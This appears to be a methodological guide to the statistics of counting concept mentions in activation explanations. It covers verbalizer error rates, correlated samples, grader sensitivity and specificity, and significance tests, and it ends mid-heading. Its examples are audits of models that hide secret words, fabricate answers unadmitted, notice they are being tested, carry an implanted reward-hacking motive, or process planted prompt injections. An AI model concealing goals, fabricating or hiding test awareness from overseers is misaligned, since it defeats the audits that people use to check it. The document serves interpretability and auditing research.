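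The verbalizer named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same each time, the difference must come from the activations.

If the activations encode the secret word at every position, *s* is between 0.12 and 0.25 and *f* is at most 0.028. If only some positions encode it, *s* is higher at those positions. With these values, a true gap of 30 points between two conditions would appear as about 3 to 7 points. The gap would be in the right direction, but a small sample could easily miss it.

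The background rate can be lower still. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it could not complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool. They kept the cases where it invented the answer without admitting it, sampled 48 explanations for each, and had a judge score whether each explanation indicated the information was made up. On transcripts with no fabrication, about 1% of explanations passed the judge's threshold.

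The choice of question can also make a count useless. Torrielli and colleagues tested Tensor Trust, a dataset of human-written attempts to hijack a model's instructions. The judge marked 68% to 86% of all positions as being about the threat, and it marked positions inside the attack text less often than positions outside it. The prompt in this dataset tells the model to protect an access code, so explanations also met the judge's criterion when the model was just obeying the prompt. If the attack text is where the concept should be present, *s* − *f* is negative here, and comparing counts would favor the wrong positions.

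### Correlated errors and shared bias

Even when the background cancels, each mention rate has random error because it comes from a sample. Collecting more explanations reduces this error, but by less if the explanations tend to be wrong together.

Score each explanation as 1 if it mentions the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and let ρ be the correlation between any two scores. The variance of the sum of *m* scores has *m* variance terms, each equal to σ², and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their mean:

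Var(mean) = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the scores are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many explanations the researcher collects. Statisticians call the quantity in square brackets the design effect. Dividing *m* by it gives the number of independent explanations that would have the same variance. When ρ is positive, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

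With 50 independent explanations, the 23% mention rate from the earlier example has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the correlation between explanations is 0.2, the standard error is almost 20 points, which is larger than the 13.5-point gap the researcher hopes to detect. Increasing the sample to 1,000 explanations reduces it only to about 19 points. At that correlation, 50 explanations give the same precision as 4.6 independent ones, and 1,000 give the same precision as just under 5.

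A correlation of this kind could arise if all the explanations come from one transcript, in which case the remedy is to use more transcripts. If explanations from different transcripts are independent, 50 explanations from each of 20 transcripts are equivalent to about 93 independent explanations. Taking 5 from each of 200 transcripts also gives 1,000 explanations in total, but these are equivalent to about 556 independent ones.

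Averaging does not remove a bias that all the explanations share. If every explanation is too likely to mention a concept, the average will be too high by the same amount, and a larger sample will only make the estimate of that wrong number more precise. One possible source of such bias is the warm start on Claude's summaries. If Claude tends to describe unusual prompts as contrived, the verbalizer may have learned to do the same for every transcript.

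Averaging can't remove this kind of error, but subtracting one condition's mention rate from the other's can, if the bias adds the same amount to both. This supports the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to use mention rates to compare conditions, not as absolute measurements. Subtraction can't correct for low sensitivity, though, because a verbalizer that rarely mentions the concept even when it is present will still shrink the gap between conditions.

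### What changes between repeated explanations

Researchers can repeat a measurement in several ways, and each leaves some sources of error unchanged.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from one activation | The verbalizer's random choice of words | The activation, the text and the verbalizer |
| Explaining neighbouring tokens | The activation, often only slightly | Most of the text, and the verbalizer |
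| Explaining separate transcripts | The text and the activations | The verbalizer, and sometimes a shared prompt template |
| Using separately trained verbalizers | Habits that differ between training runs | The activation and the text, and often the source of the warm-start summaries |

Errors are least independent when all the explanations are sampled from one activation. Using separate transcripts and using separate verbalizers each vary something the other leaves fixed, so researchers should do both when they can.

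### Resampling one activation

Repeated sampling shows how likely the verbalizer is to write a claim for a particular activation. This helps filter out claims that appeared by chance. But if the verbalizer writes the same false claim nine times out of ten, about ninety of a hundred samples will contain it.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* tests how far agreement between samples can be trusted. It uses four activation oracles and a set of models that each conceal one of 20 words. Each oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt and had to name the word. The 20 words, 100 prompts and 3 wordings of the question gave 6,000 cases for each oracle and method.

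The study compares five ways to attach a confidence to an answer:

- **Agreement:** sample twenty answers and use the share that give the most common one.
- **Candidate scoring:** calculate the probability of each of the 20 possible words and choose the highest.
- **Answer probability:** let the oracle answer once and use the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.
- **Label scoring:** ask how confident the oracle is and calculate the probability of the reply "very high" compared with four lower labels.
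- **Stated confidence:** ask the oracle to write a number from 0 to 100.

A confidence score should be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A score should also rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

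| Method | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement at temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful sign of whether its answer is correct. One oracle gave "100" in nearly every case, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. When asked about a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer, but agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

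Agreement between explanations is informative, but how informative depends heavily on the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, the oracle mostly repeats itself, whether or not it is right. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.61 to 0.04, while accuracy at naming the secret word stayed between 20% and 22%. The best temperature varied from 1 to 2 between oracles, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose one that worked reasonably well. Without such examples, a researcher can't assume that 75% agreement means a 75% chance of being right.

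Sampling more answers soon stops helping. Going from ten answers to twenty changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02 for any oracle. In 44% to 64% of cases, none of the twenty answers contained the secret word.

In those same cases, candidate scoring still found the word 23% to 30% of the time, against 5% for a blind guess, so the information was sometimes there. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were outside the list of 20 words. The oracles wrote generic answers like "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real word. Candidate scoring avoids this problem, but it requires the researcher to know the possible answers in advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal does not know them.

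Known answers can also be used to rescale a confidence score. In the study, a correction fitted on a random half of the cases made nearly every method well calibrated on the other half. For answer probability on the Qwen3-8B oracle, the ECE fell from 0.26 to about 0.02. Rescaling doesn't change which answers rank highest, so the AUROC stayed the same. The AUROC of answer probability was close to that of agreement on three oracles and somewhat worse on Gemma-2-9B, and answer probability needed one generated answer instead of twenty.

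However, the two random halves contained the same secret words. When the correction came from ten words and was tested on the other ten, the ECE on Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.17 to 0.13, and on Gemma-2-9B it rose from 0.07 to about 0.10. An auditor is more likely to face this harder case, because there are usually no labelled examples of the concept under investigation.

These results come from oracles that give one short answer, so the exact figures may not apply to the longer explanations of an NLA, but the limits of resampling should be similar. If a researcher can generate only twenty explanations to estimate a mention rate, taking them all from one activation is probably a poor choice.

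### Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim when it appears in the explanations of several tokens. To test this, they ran their Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. For each claim in the final token's explanation, they counted how many of the earlier explanations also contained it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

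This supports the rule, with some limits. The test covered only claims about the input text, which a judge could check, so it doesn't show that recurring claims about the model's thoughts are more reliable. Recurrence may also partly reflect how general a claim is, since general claims are right more often and probably recur more often. The researchers report the effects of generality and recurrence separately, so it is unclear how much more reliable a recurring claim is than an equally specific one that doesn't recur.

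Correlation makes recurrence weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a true claim appears at 60% of positions and a false one at 20%, and a researcher sees a claim at 6 of 10 positions. These rates are hypothetical. If the positions are independent, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim being true, is

(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ = 729 / 16 ≈ 46

But neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text. A verbalizer that confuses one Korean chronicle with another at one token is likely to make the same mistake at the next. If the correlation between positions is about 0.26, the design effect makes ten positions worth only three independent ones. A rough correction raises the likelihood ratio to the power 3/10:

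46^0.3 ≈ 3

Suppose a quarter of such claims are true to begin with, which is close to the rate for specific details in the Opus 4.6 explanations. If positions were independent, six mentions would raise the probability that a claim is true to about 94%. After correcting for correlation between positions, the probability rises to only about 50%. Nobody has published that correlation for NLAs, so it is unclear which figure is closer for them.

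Requiring claims to recur can also discard true ones. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned a model's secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Explanations were about equally likely to mention fabricated information at any token in the invented passage. When they averaged the activations over a window of tokens and explained the result, the secret word appeared less often as the window widened. Detection of fabrication improved until the window grew wider than the invented passage, then declined. A concept that the model represents at only one token would fail a test for recurrence even if the verbalizer had described it correctly.

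Conversely, many mentions can come from one cause. Torrielli and colleagues studied transcripts in which someone had planted a malicious instruction in the data a model was processing. Explanations about the threat were 13 to 66 times as common inside the planted text as outside it. Mentions at twenty adjacent tokens there may be good evidence of one planted instruction, but they aren't twenty separate observations of how the model responds to attacks.

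They also measured how the results change when an auditor requires more than one relevant explanation. The auditor explained only 5% of a transcript's positions, chosen by a simple classifier that looked at the layout of the chat. For the models with secret words, this found at least one relevant explanation 96% as often as explaining every position did. When the auditor needed three, the figure fell to 57%. For planted instructions, it fell from 99.5% to 78.5%. These figures measure whether explanations were about the threat, and a relevant explanation can still contain false claims.

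### Using separate transcripts

Errors in explanations from different transcripts are more independent because the text changes. A mistake prompted by a passage about Korean history is unlikely to recur in a conversation about electronic locks. But the explanations may still share some errors, because they all come from the same verbalizer and even a large set of transcripts may have a lot in common.

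*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* tests each oracle on 6,000 secret-word cases, but these cover only 20 words, with 300 cases per word. With the agreement method on Qwen3-8B, accuracy ranged from 83% for "moon" to 12% for "rock". This spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.18 between cases that share a word. The design effect is then about 55, so for estimating accuracy on a new word, the 6,000 cases are equivalent to around 110 independent ones. The standard error of the overall accuracy is nearly 5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if one treats the cases as independent.

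The study handles this by resampling whole words, keeping their 300 cases together. It also resamples words, prompts and questions at the same time. The main comparisons between confidence methods came out the same way in at least 98% of resamples. They are much more stable than the accuracy figures, probably because all the methods were tested on the same words, so a hard word lowered every method's score. The background rate cancels between two conditions in a similar way.

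The same issue can arise with transcripts. Fifty test transcripts that all come from one benchmark and begin with the same instructions may behave more like fifty cases of one secret word than like fifty independent tests. A high mention rate could reflect something unusual about that benchmark. Fifty more transcripts from it wouldn't help much, but a few from other benchmarks might.

### Using separately trained verbalizers

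When the same verbalizer explains every transcript, a researcher can't detect its tendencies without training another verbalizer, however varied the transcripts are.

Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs with each version of their recipe, changing only the random seed. Results on the fabrication test varied so much between seeds that they decided not to use it to compare recipes. Taking 48 samples per case could reduce the noise from one verbalizer's random choice of words, but not the differences between verbalizers. They did use the test to compare window sizes, because they could apply every window size to the same verbalizers.

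The likely explanation is that *s* in the mention-rate formula varies between training runs. One verbalizer may have learned to write that information is invented, while another learned to describe the same activation as a routine status report. A low mention rate from one verbalizer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Training with new seeds doesn't remove every shared error. In these experiments, all the verbalizers started from descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, so they could have inherited the same assumptions from it. Agreement between an NLA trained on Claude's summaries and one trained on another model's, such as the Qwen summaries that Lek and colleagues used, would be more convincing than agreement between two seeds. However, both NLAs would still start as copies of the target model.

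The values of *s* and *f* can also change during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often an NLA mentioned a model's implanted motive at different stages and found an unexplained spike about halfway through. Bazzani and Mossing found that in the later part of training, their NLAs became worse at revealing when a text was written and how a model had solved a maths problem, while reconstruction was still improving.

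A researcher therefore has to use the same verbalizer, at the same stage of training, for both conditions. Suppose the verbalizer in the earlier example has s = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and a more cautious one has s = 0.2 and f = 0.01. Like the first verbalizer, the cautious one gives a higher mention rate in condition A (8.6%) than in condition B (2.9%), which is correct because the concept is more common in A. But if the researcher used the cautious verbalizer for A and the other for B, the rates would be 8.6% and 9.5%, and the concept would appear more common in B.

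## Turning explanations into counts

The reliability of a mention rate depends on how the researcher decides what counts as a mention. The researcher has to define the concept and choose the tokens to explain, the grader, and the rule for combining many graded explanations into one grade per transcript. Any of these choices can create a false difference between two conditions or hide a real one, so it is safest to make them before comparing the conditions.

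### Defining a mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a language-model grader to detect explanations suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test or benchmark from those that only describe the task's format or subject. These excerpts show where they drew the line:

| Source of the transcript | Counts as a mention | Doesn't count |
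|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| GPQA, a set of hard science questions | "a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" | "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" |

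An explanation counts if it names an AI benchmark, but not if it names an exam for people. This rule is reasonable because students often paste exam questions into chatbots. But "GPQA-style" could also describe a question's format, so some of the explanations that count are debatable.

Torrielli and colleagues defined the same concept more broadly. Their grader decides whether the explanation indicates that the model is aware of being "tested, evaluated, graded, examined, or watched". Under that wording, the Indian chemistry exam might well count. Both definitions are valid, but a 10% mention rate under one can't be compared with 10% under the other.

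With a loose definition, a researcher can also count descriptions of the text as states of the model. For transcripts containing lies, Torrielli and colleagues asked whether each explanation indicated that the model was deceiving, lying or concealing something. With Llama-3.3-70B, 86% of the explanations that got a yes came from transcripts whose system prompt told the model to lie, and 68% came from tokens inside a system message. An explanation of the instruction "lie to the user" got a yes even though the model had not yet written anything.

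A written definition should specify whether the concept has to belong to the model or may just appear in the text. It should also cover awkward cases such as denials ("no sign of a test"), quotations and hypotheticals. Trying the definition on a few dozen explanations outside the comparison usually turns up more of these cases.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens per transcript from the model's responses in any turn, excluding tool calls. Torrielli and colleagues describe two other teams that used fixed positions. One read only the last token before a maths answer. The other read eight evenly spaced tokens per transcript and found that the explanations mostly described the local text format.

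Random sampling has a clear advantage for counting, because the share of sampled explanations that mention a concept estimates the share across all response tokens. Its weakness is that it can miss a concept that appears in only a few places. Suppose a model considers whether it is being tested during 60 tokens of a 3,000-token response. Those tokens are 2% of the response, so 50 random draws miss them all with probability

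0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

This happened to some extent in Anthropic's blackmail test, where the model sometimes wrote openly that the scenario looked like a test. The NLA flagged fewer of these transcripts than a grader reading the model's own words did. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But they also found that explanations of tokens next to the statement didn't mention a test, so a larger sample might not have helped much.

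An auditor is more likely to find a relevant explanation by choosing tokens deliberately than by choosing them at random. Torrielli and colleagues generated an explanation for every token in their transcripts, 4.7 million in all, so they could check which selection methods would have found the relevant ones. Explaining the 5% of tokens chosen by their chat-layout classifier found at least one relevant explanation almost as often as explaining every token, both for planted instructions and for secret words. Explaining a random 5% found one 76% as often as explaining every token for planted instructions, and 59% as often for secret words. The transcripts were short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% meant roughly 4 to 13 explanations.

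They also ranked tokens by measurements of the model's computation, such as how strongly a few dimensions dominate the activation. This did worse than using the chat layout in most cases. In seven of the ten model and dataset pairs where relevant explanations were uncommon, the top-ranked token never had a relevant explanation in any transcript. Often the measurement had picked out a kind of token, such as the first in a transcript, where a few dimensions dominate regardless of the text.

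Targeted selection is good for finding a concept but poorly suited to measuring how common it is. The layout classifier learned from explanations that a grader had marked, so by design it picks tokens whose explanations mention the concept more often than average. It may also work better in one condition than the other. If test transcripts are long coding sessions and user transcripts are short chats, the tokens whose explanations are most likely to mention the concept are different kinds of tokens in each.

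A workable compromise is to explain a random sample of response tokens plus a few fixed positions, such as the start of the assistant's turn, and to report the two counts separately. The fixed positions matter because some concepts appear mostly there, as the secret words did for Bazzani and Mossing. A sample of response tokens would also miss the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the marker isn't a response token.

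Averaging activations over a window covers long transcripts with less compute. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on windows of up to 256 tokens, and it recovered secret words from wide windows better than an NLA trained only on single tokens. Both conditions need the same window width, because widening the window weakens some concepts and strengthens others.

### String matching, model graders and clustering

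The grader that needs the least computation is a search for particular words. It is fast, gives the same result every time, and works well when the concept is a word. Torrielli and colleagues searched explanations for a model's secret word, and their language-model grader marked 98% of the explanations containing it as relevant. Of all the explanations the grader marked as relevant, 88% to 93% contained the word. The rest presumably described it indirectly, as "name of the celestial body" does for "moon".

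String matching does much worse with concepts that have many phrasings. In transcripts with planted instructions, explanations named the attack with phrases such as "prompt injection" or "hidden instruction" at 5 to 181 of roughly 110,000 tokens per model. Nearly all of these tokens were inside the planted text, so the phrases were reliable, but they missed almost everything. The language-model grader flagged 22% to 34% of the tokens inside the planted text and under 2% of the other tokens in the same message.

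A search can just as easily match text it shouldn't. A search for "test" will match unit tests in every coding transcript, and a careless search for "ship" will match "relationship". These errors don't cancel out between conditions if one condition has more code in it.

Anthropic's researchers ran into the limits of string matching when they audited a model with a hidden motive. They had trained the model to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They then searched for terms related to this motive in explanations from nine prompts, at successive stages of the NLA's training. Mentions generally rose, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. The researchers suggest the spike could be noise in the string matching, or that an NLA's ability to report any single concept doesn't improve steadily.

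The count can't distinguish these possibilities. It covers only nine prompts with one token each, so a few explanations that happen to use a listed word could produce a visible jump. The next step is to read the matching explanations from the spike and from the stages on either side. It would also help to count similar machine-learning terms unrelated to the motive, as a control for the reward-model terms. If the control terms spiked too, the verbalizer was probably just writing more about machine learning at that stage. The same team used a similar control in the language-switching investigation, where they counted mentions of other foreign languages alongside the one the model was about to use.

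A language-model grader can recognize paraphrases and apply a written definition, but it makes errors too. It may be too generous when the question names the concept, because almost any text can be read as hinting at it. Bazzani and Mossing avoided this in their secret-word test by having the grader use the explanation to guess three words, without telling it the right one. Lek and colleagues ran their graders at temperature zero, and for multiple-choice questions about pairs of similar texts they tried the answers in both orders. When a grader reported a writing defect, it had to quote the words at fault, and the software rejected the report if the quotation wasn't in the explanation. The same rule would suit a grader looking for mentions of a concept.

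Clustering groups explanations with similar content, without needing a theme defined in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention it as one way for AI agents to find patterns across many activations. It could reveal a theme that nobody thought to search for, but it is a poor basis for a count. Most of the words in NLA explanations describe the type of document and the surrounding text, so the clusters will probably follow genre, with mentions of testing scattered across several of them. Someone also has to name each cluster after seeing it, and changing the number of clusters changes the counts. A researcher who finds an interesting cluster can define its theme and then count that theme in new transcripts.

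### What 97% agreement shows

Two of Anthropic's researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with their language-model grader on 97% of them, disagreeing on five or six. This is a good result for a distinction as fine as the one in the table, but the agreement rate is less informative when mentions are rare. If 3% of a sample mentions a test, a grader that always answers "no" will be right 97% of the time.

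Two separate rates are more useful:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of explanations that really mention the concept and that the grader flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of explanations that don't mention the concept and that the grader leaves unflagged.

A grader that always answers no has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Both rates measure only how accurately a grader reads the explanations, so a grader can score 100% on both even if half of what the verbalizer writes is made up.

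Measuring a grader's error rates also requires hand labels that weren't used to tune it. For a different grader, which scored reports from an auditing agent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues labelled 22 reports, adjusted the instructions until the grader matched their labels, then froze it. Because the instructions were adjusted to fit those 22 reports, the perfect match is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on other reports.

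### From fifty grades to one

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as aware of being tested if the grader flagged any one of its 50 explanations. If the grader wrongly flags each explanation with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flags is

1 − (1 − a)⁵⁰

At *a* = 3%, this comes to 78%. An error rate that sounds small for single explanations would make the transcript count almost useless.

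The real grader did far better than that. As a control, the researchers used 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and the rule flagged two of them, or 4%. Solving the formula for *a* gives

a = 1 − 0.96^(1/50) ≈ 0.0008

or about 0.08% per explanation. So the 3% disagreement in the hand-graded sample can't be the false-positive rate on ordinary transcripts, unless the errors are heavily concentrated in a few of them. The sample may have contained many borderline cases, or the grader may have erred mostly by missing mentions.

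Errors probably cluster in certain transcripts. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, in which many explanations would have mentioned tests. If errors were perfectly correlated within a transcript, a 3% error rate per explanation would mean that only 3% of transcripts were flagged. The actual share lies somewhere between that and the share expected if errors were independent, so researchers have to measure it on whole transcripts.

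Hand-grading a few hundred individual explanations can't show that the any-of-50 rule rarely flags transcripts by mistake, even if every grade is correct. Suppose a researcher tests the grader on 186 explanations that don't mention the concept, and it gets every one right. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.6% (with 95% confidence), and at that rate the any-of-50 rule would wrongly flag 55% of transcripts if errors were independent. Ruling out a rate above 0.08% would take about 3,700 explanations without an error. Running the whole procedure on control transcripts takes much less work, but 50 transcripts give only a rough estimate. Two flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

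The 4% also applies only to this rule, with 50 tokens explained per transcript. With 500, the same error rate per explanation would flag about 34% of transcripts. A comparison between two conditions therefore needs the same number of explanations per transcript in both. Explaining every twentieth token would give longer transcripts more chances to be flagged, and test transcripts may well be longer.

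The any-of-50 rule also distorts real differences. If explanations mention the concept 5% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, the rule flags 92% and 99.5% of transcripts, so a twofold difference nearly disappears. With mention rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it flags 4.9% and 9.5%, which nearly preserves the ratio.

Requiring more flagged explanations before flagging a transcript reduces false alarms but also misses more rare concepts. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of explanations, requiring five flags out of 50 instead of one cuts the share of transcripts wrongly flagged from 78% to under 2%. But if 4% of a transcript's explanations really mention the concept and the grader finds them all, the same change cuts the chance of flagging that transcript from 87% to 5%.

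The researchers call their rule "arbitrary". The any-of-50 rule makes sense if the question is whether the model ever suspected a test, since one moment of suspicion may be enough to change its behaviour. For comparing conditions, the number of flagged explanations in each transcript is a better measure, and it requires no threshold. A researcher who wants a threshold can report results for one, three and five flags, and be wary of a finding that appears at only one of them.

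### Correcting for grader errors

A researcher who knows a grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can estimate the true mention rate *r* from *p*, the share of explanations the grader flags. The correction works like the one for the verbalizer's errors, with Se in place of *s* and 1 − Sp in place of *f*.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

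r = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The grader's error rates are easier to measure than the verbalizer's, because a person can read an explanation and decide whether it mentions a test.

Suppose hand labels show that the grader flags 45 of 50 real mentions (Se = 0.90) and leaves 144 of 150 other explanations unflagged (Sp = 0.96). It flags 12% of explanations from test transcripts and 6% from user transcripts. The corrected rates are

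Tests: (0.12 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.86 = 9.3%

Users: (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.86 = 2.3%

The difference grows from 6 points to 7, and the ratio from 2 to 4. Most of the flags on user transcripts were errors.

The ratio is sensitive to the specificity, which 150 labels estimate only roughly. If the specificity is 0.94, the user rate is zero, and if it is 0.98, the user rate is 4.5%. The difference between conditions stays at about 7 points in either case, because the same specificity applies to both conditions and cancels.

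The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction works only when J is above zero, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that the standard error grows roughly as 1/J. With J at 0.86, a 2-point error in the flagged share becomes 2.3 points in the estimate, but with J at 0.44 it becomes 4.5. The formula can't recover information the grader missed, so a weak grader needs a better definition or a better model.

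The error rates are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes their uncertainty, and a way to divide a fixed number of hand labels that narrows the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the procedure on real data. It estimates how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points, using a language model's judgments of 65,704 pairs. Based on hand labels, the model had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The interval comes from resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the sensitivity and specificity each time. For explanations, the equivalent is to resample whole transcripts.

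Because mentions are rare, a researcher may hand-label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged explanations. This is fine as long as the researcher weights the labels back to the full set. Without weighting, the estimate of the grader's sensitivity can be badly wrong. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 explanations. A person labels 100 of the flagged ones and finds 80 real mentions, then labels 100 of the unflagged ones and finds 2. Dividing 80 by 82 gives a sensitivity of 98%. But the unflagged sample represents 9,800 explanations, so the grader probably missed about 196 mentions and caught about 160, which gives a sensitivity of about 45%.

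### Combining hand labels with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small hand-labelled sample to correct the grader's count directly, without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. The researcher draws a random sample from one condition, labels it by hand, and also runs the grader on it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version of the estimator in a form equivalent to

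r = (hand rate in sample) + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in sample)

The term in brackets is the difference between the share of flagged explanations in the sample and the share in the full set, and it is used to correct the hand-labelled rate. The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's flags track the hand labels. If they don't track them at all, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the hand labels.

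Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 explanations. In a random sample of 200, a person finds 20 mentions (10%). The grader flags 26 (13%), of which 18 are right. The sample has slightly too many flagged explanations, so the estimate should come down a little. The best λ here is about 0.67:

r = 0.10 + 0.67 × (0.12 − 0.13) ≈ 0.093

The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the hand labels alone. Reaching that precision by hand would take roughly 470 labels. These figures assume the explanations are independent, so the 200 should come from as many different transcripts as possible.

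In Fiedler's simulations, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even with poor graders. The Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it less often than they should have when the correction for both groups used labels from only one.

### Labels from both conditions, graded blind

A grader may make different errors in the two conditions, and hand labels from only one condition won't reveal the difference. Suppose 2% of the explanations in each condition really mention being tested, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in both. Test transcripts contain many exam-style questions, which the grader sometimes mistakes for mentions of being tested, so its specificity is 0.93 for test transcripts and 0.99 for user transcripts. It flags 8.7% of the explanations from test transcripts and 2.8% of those from user transcripts, a threefold difference caused entirely by its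 extra false positives on test transcripts.

Correcting both rates with the specificity from user transcripts gives 8.6% and 2.0%, so the false difference remains and now looks more trustworthy. Correcting each rate with its own specificity gives 2.0% for both.

Fiedler found a real case of this, in which the correction reversed a result. Language models graded two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. One grader had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with labels from only one model's answers put the wrong model ahead, and the interval excluded the true value. The AI-reviewer study had a milder version of the problem, because its labelled set had no pairs in which both reviews were human. The study describes the assumption that the error rates carried over as "plausible but untested".

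Graders should also not know which condition an explanation came from. A person who expects more mentions in test transcripts may count borderline cases there as mentions, and a language model that sees the transcript may notice the test in it and wrongly record that the explanation mentioned it. Torrielli and colleagues gave their grader only the explanation and the question. A researcher grading by hand can shuffle the explanations from both conditions together and remove file names and other labels.

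This blinding is never complete, because graders can tell the source of an explanation that mentions SWE-bench. Having two people grade the same explanations separately helps show how much the grades depend on judgement. If they disagree more often in one condition than in the other, the definition probably needs another sentence.

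## Testing whether a concept is mentioned more often in one condition

Two conditions will almost never have exactly the same mention rate, because a different sample of transcripts would have given slightly different counts. A significance test shows how often sampling alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. To run a test, the researcher states or calculates four things:

1. The null hypothesis. Here it is that transcripts from both conditions are equally likely to mention the concept.
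2. The independent unit, meaning the thing the researcher sampled separately. This is usually the transcript.
3. The effect size, such as the difference between the two rates, with an interval of plausible values around it.
4. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true.

A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and it doesn't show why the rates differ.

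### Comparing two sets of transcripts

In Anthropic's control set, the any-of-50 rule flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts. Suppose the same rule flags 13 of 50 transcripts from an evaluation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| User transcripts | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The rates are 26% and 4%, a difference of 22 percentage points. Under the null hypothesis both conditions share one rate, and the best estimate of it is 15 out of 100. The standard error of the difference is then

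SE = √[0.15 × 0.85 × (1/50 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.071

and dividing the difference by its standard error gives

z = 0.22 / 0.071 ≈ 3.1

If the null hypothesis were true, z would be this far from zero, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the difference follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when one cell of the table contains only two transcripts. Fisher's exact test doesn't need the assumption. It takes the 15 flagged transcripts as given and asks how they would fall if the labels "test" and "user" had nothing to do with the flags. The probability that exactly *k* of them are user transcripts is

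C(50, k) × C(50, 15 − k) / C(100, 15)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding the results for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.0019. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.004.

The textbook 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, from 9 to 35 points. (The standard error here is 0.068 because the interval doesn't assume equal rates.) *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which textbook intervals for a difference contained the true value much less often than they should have when samples were small. The paper mentions the Newcombe interval as an alternative, which gives 8 to 36 points here. It recommends a Bayesian interval, which is easier to program and gives nearly the same range here.

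The concept is therefore very likely to be more common in the test transcripts, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The odds ratio is even less certain because it depends heavily on two user transcripts. The odds of a flag are an estimated 8.4 times as high for test transcripts, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 40.

### Intervals for rare mentions

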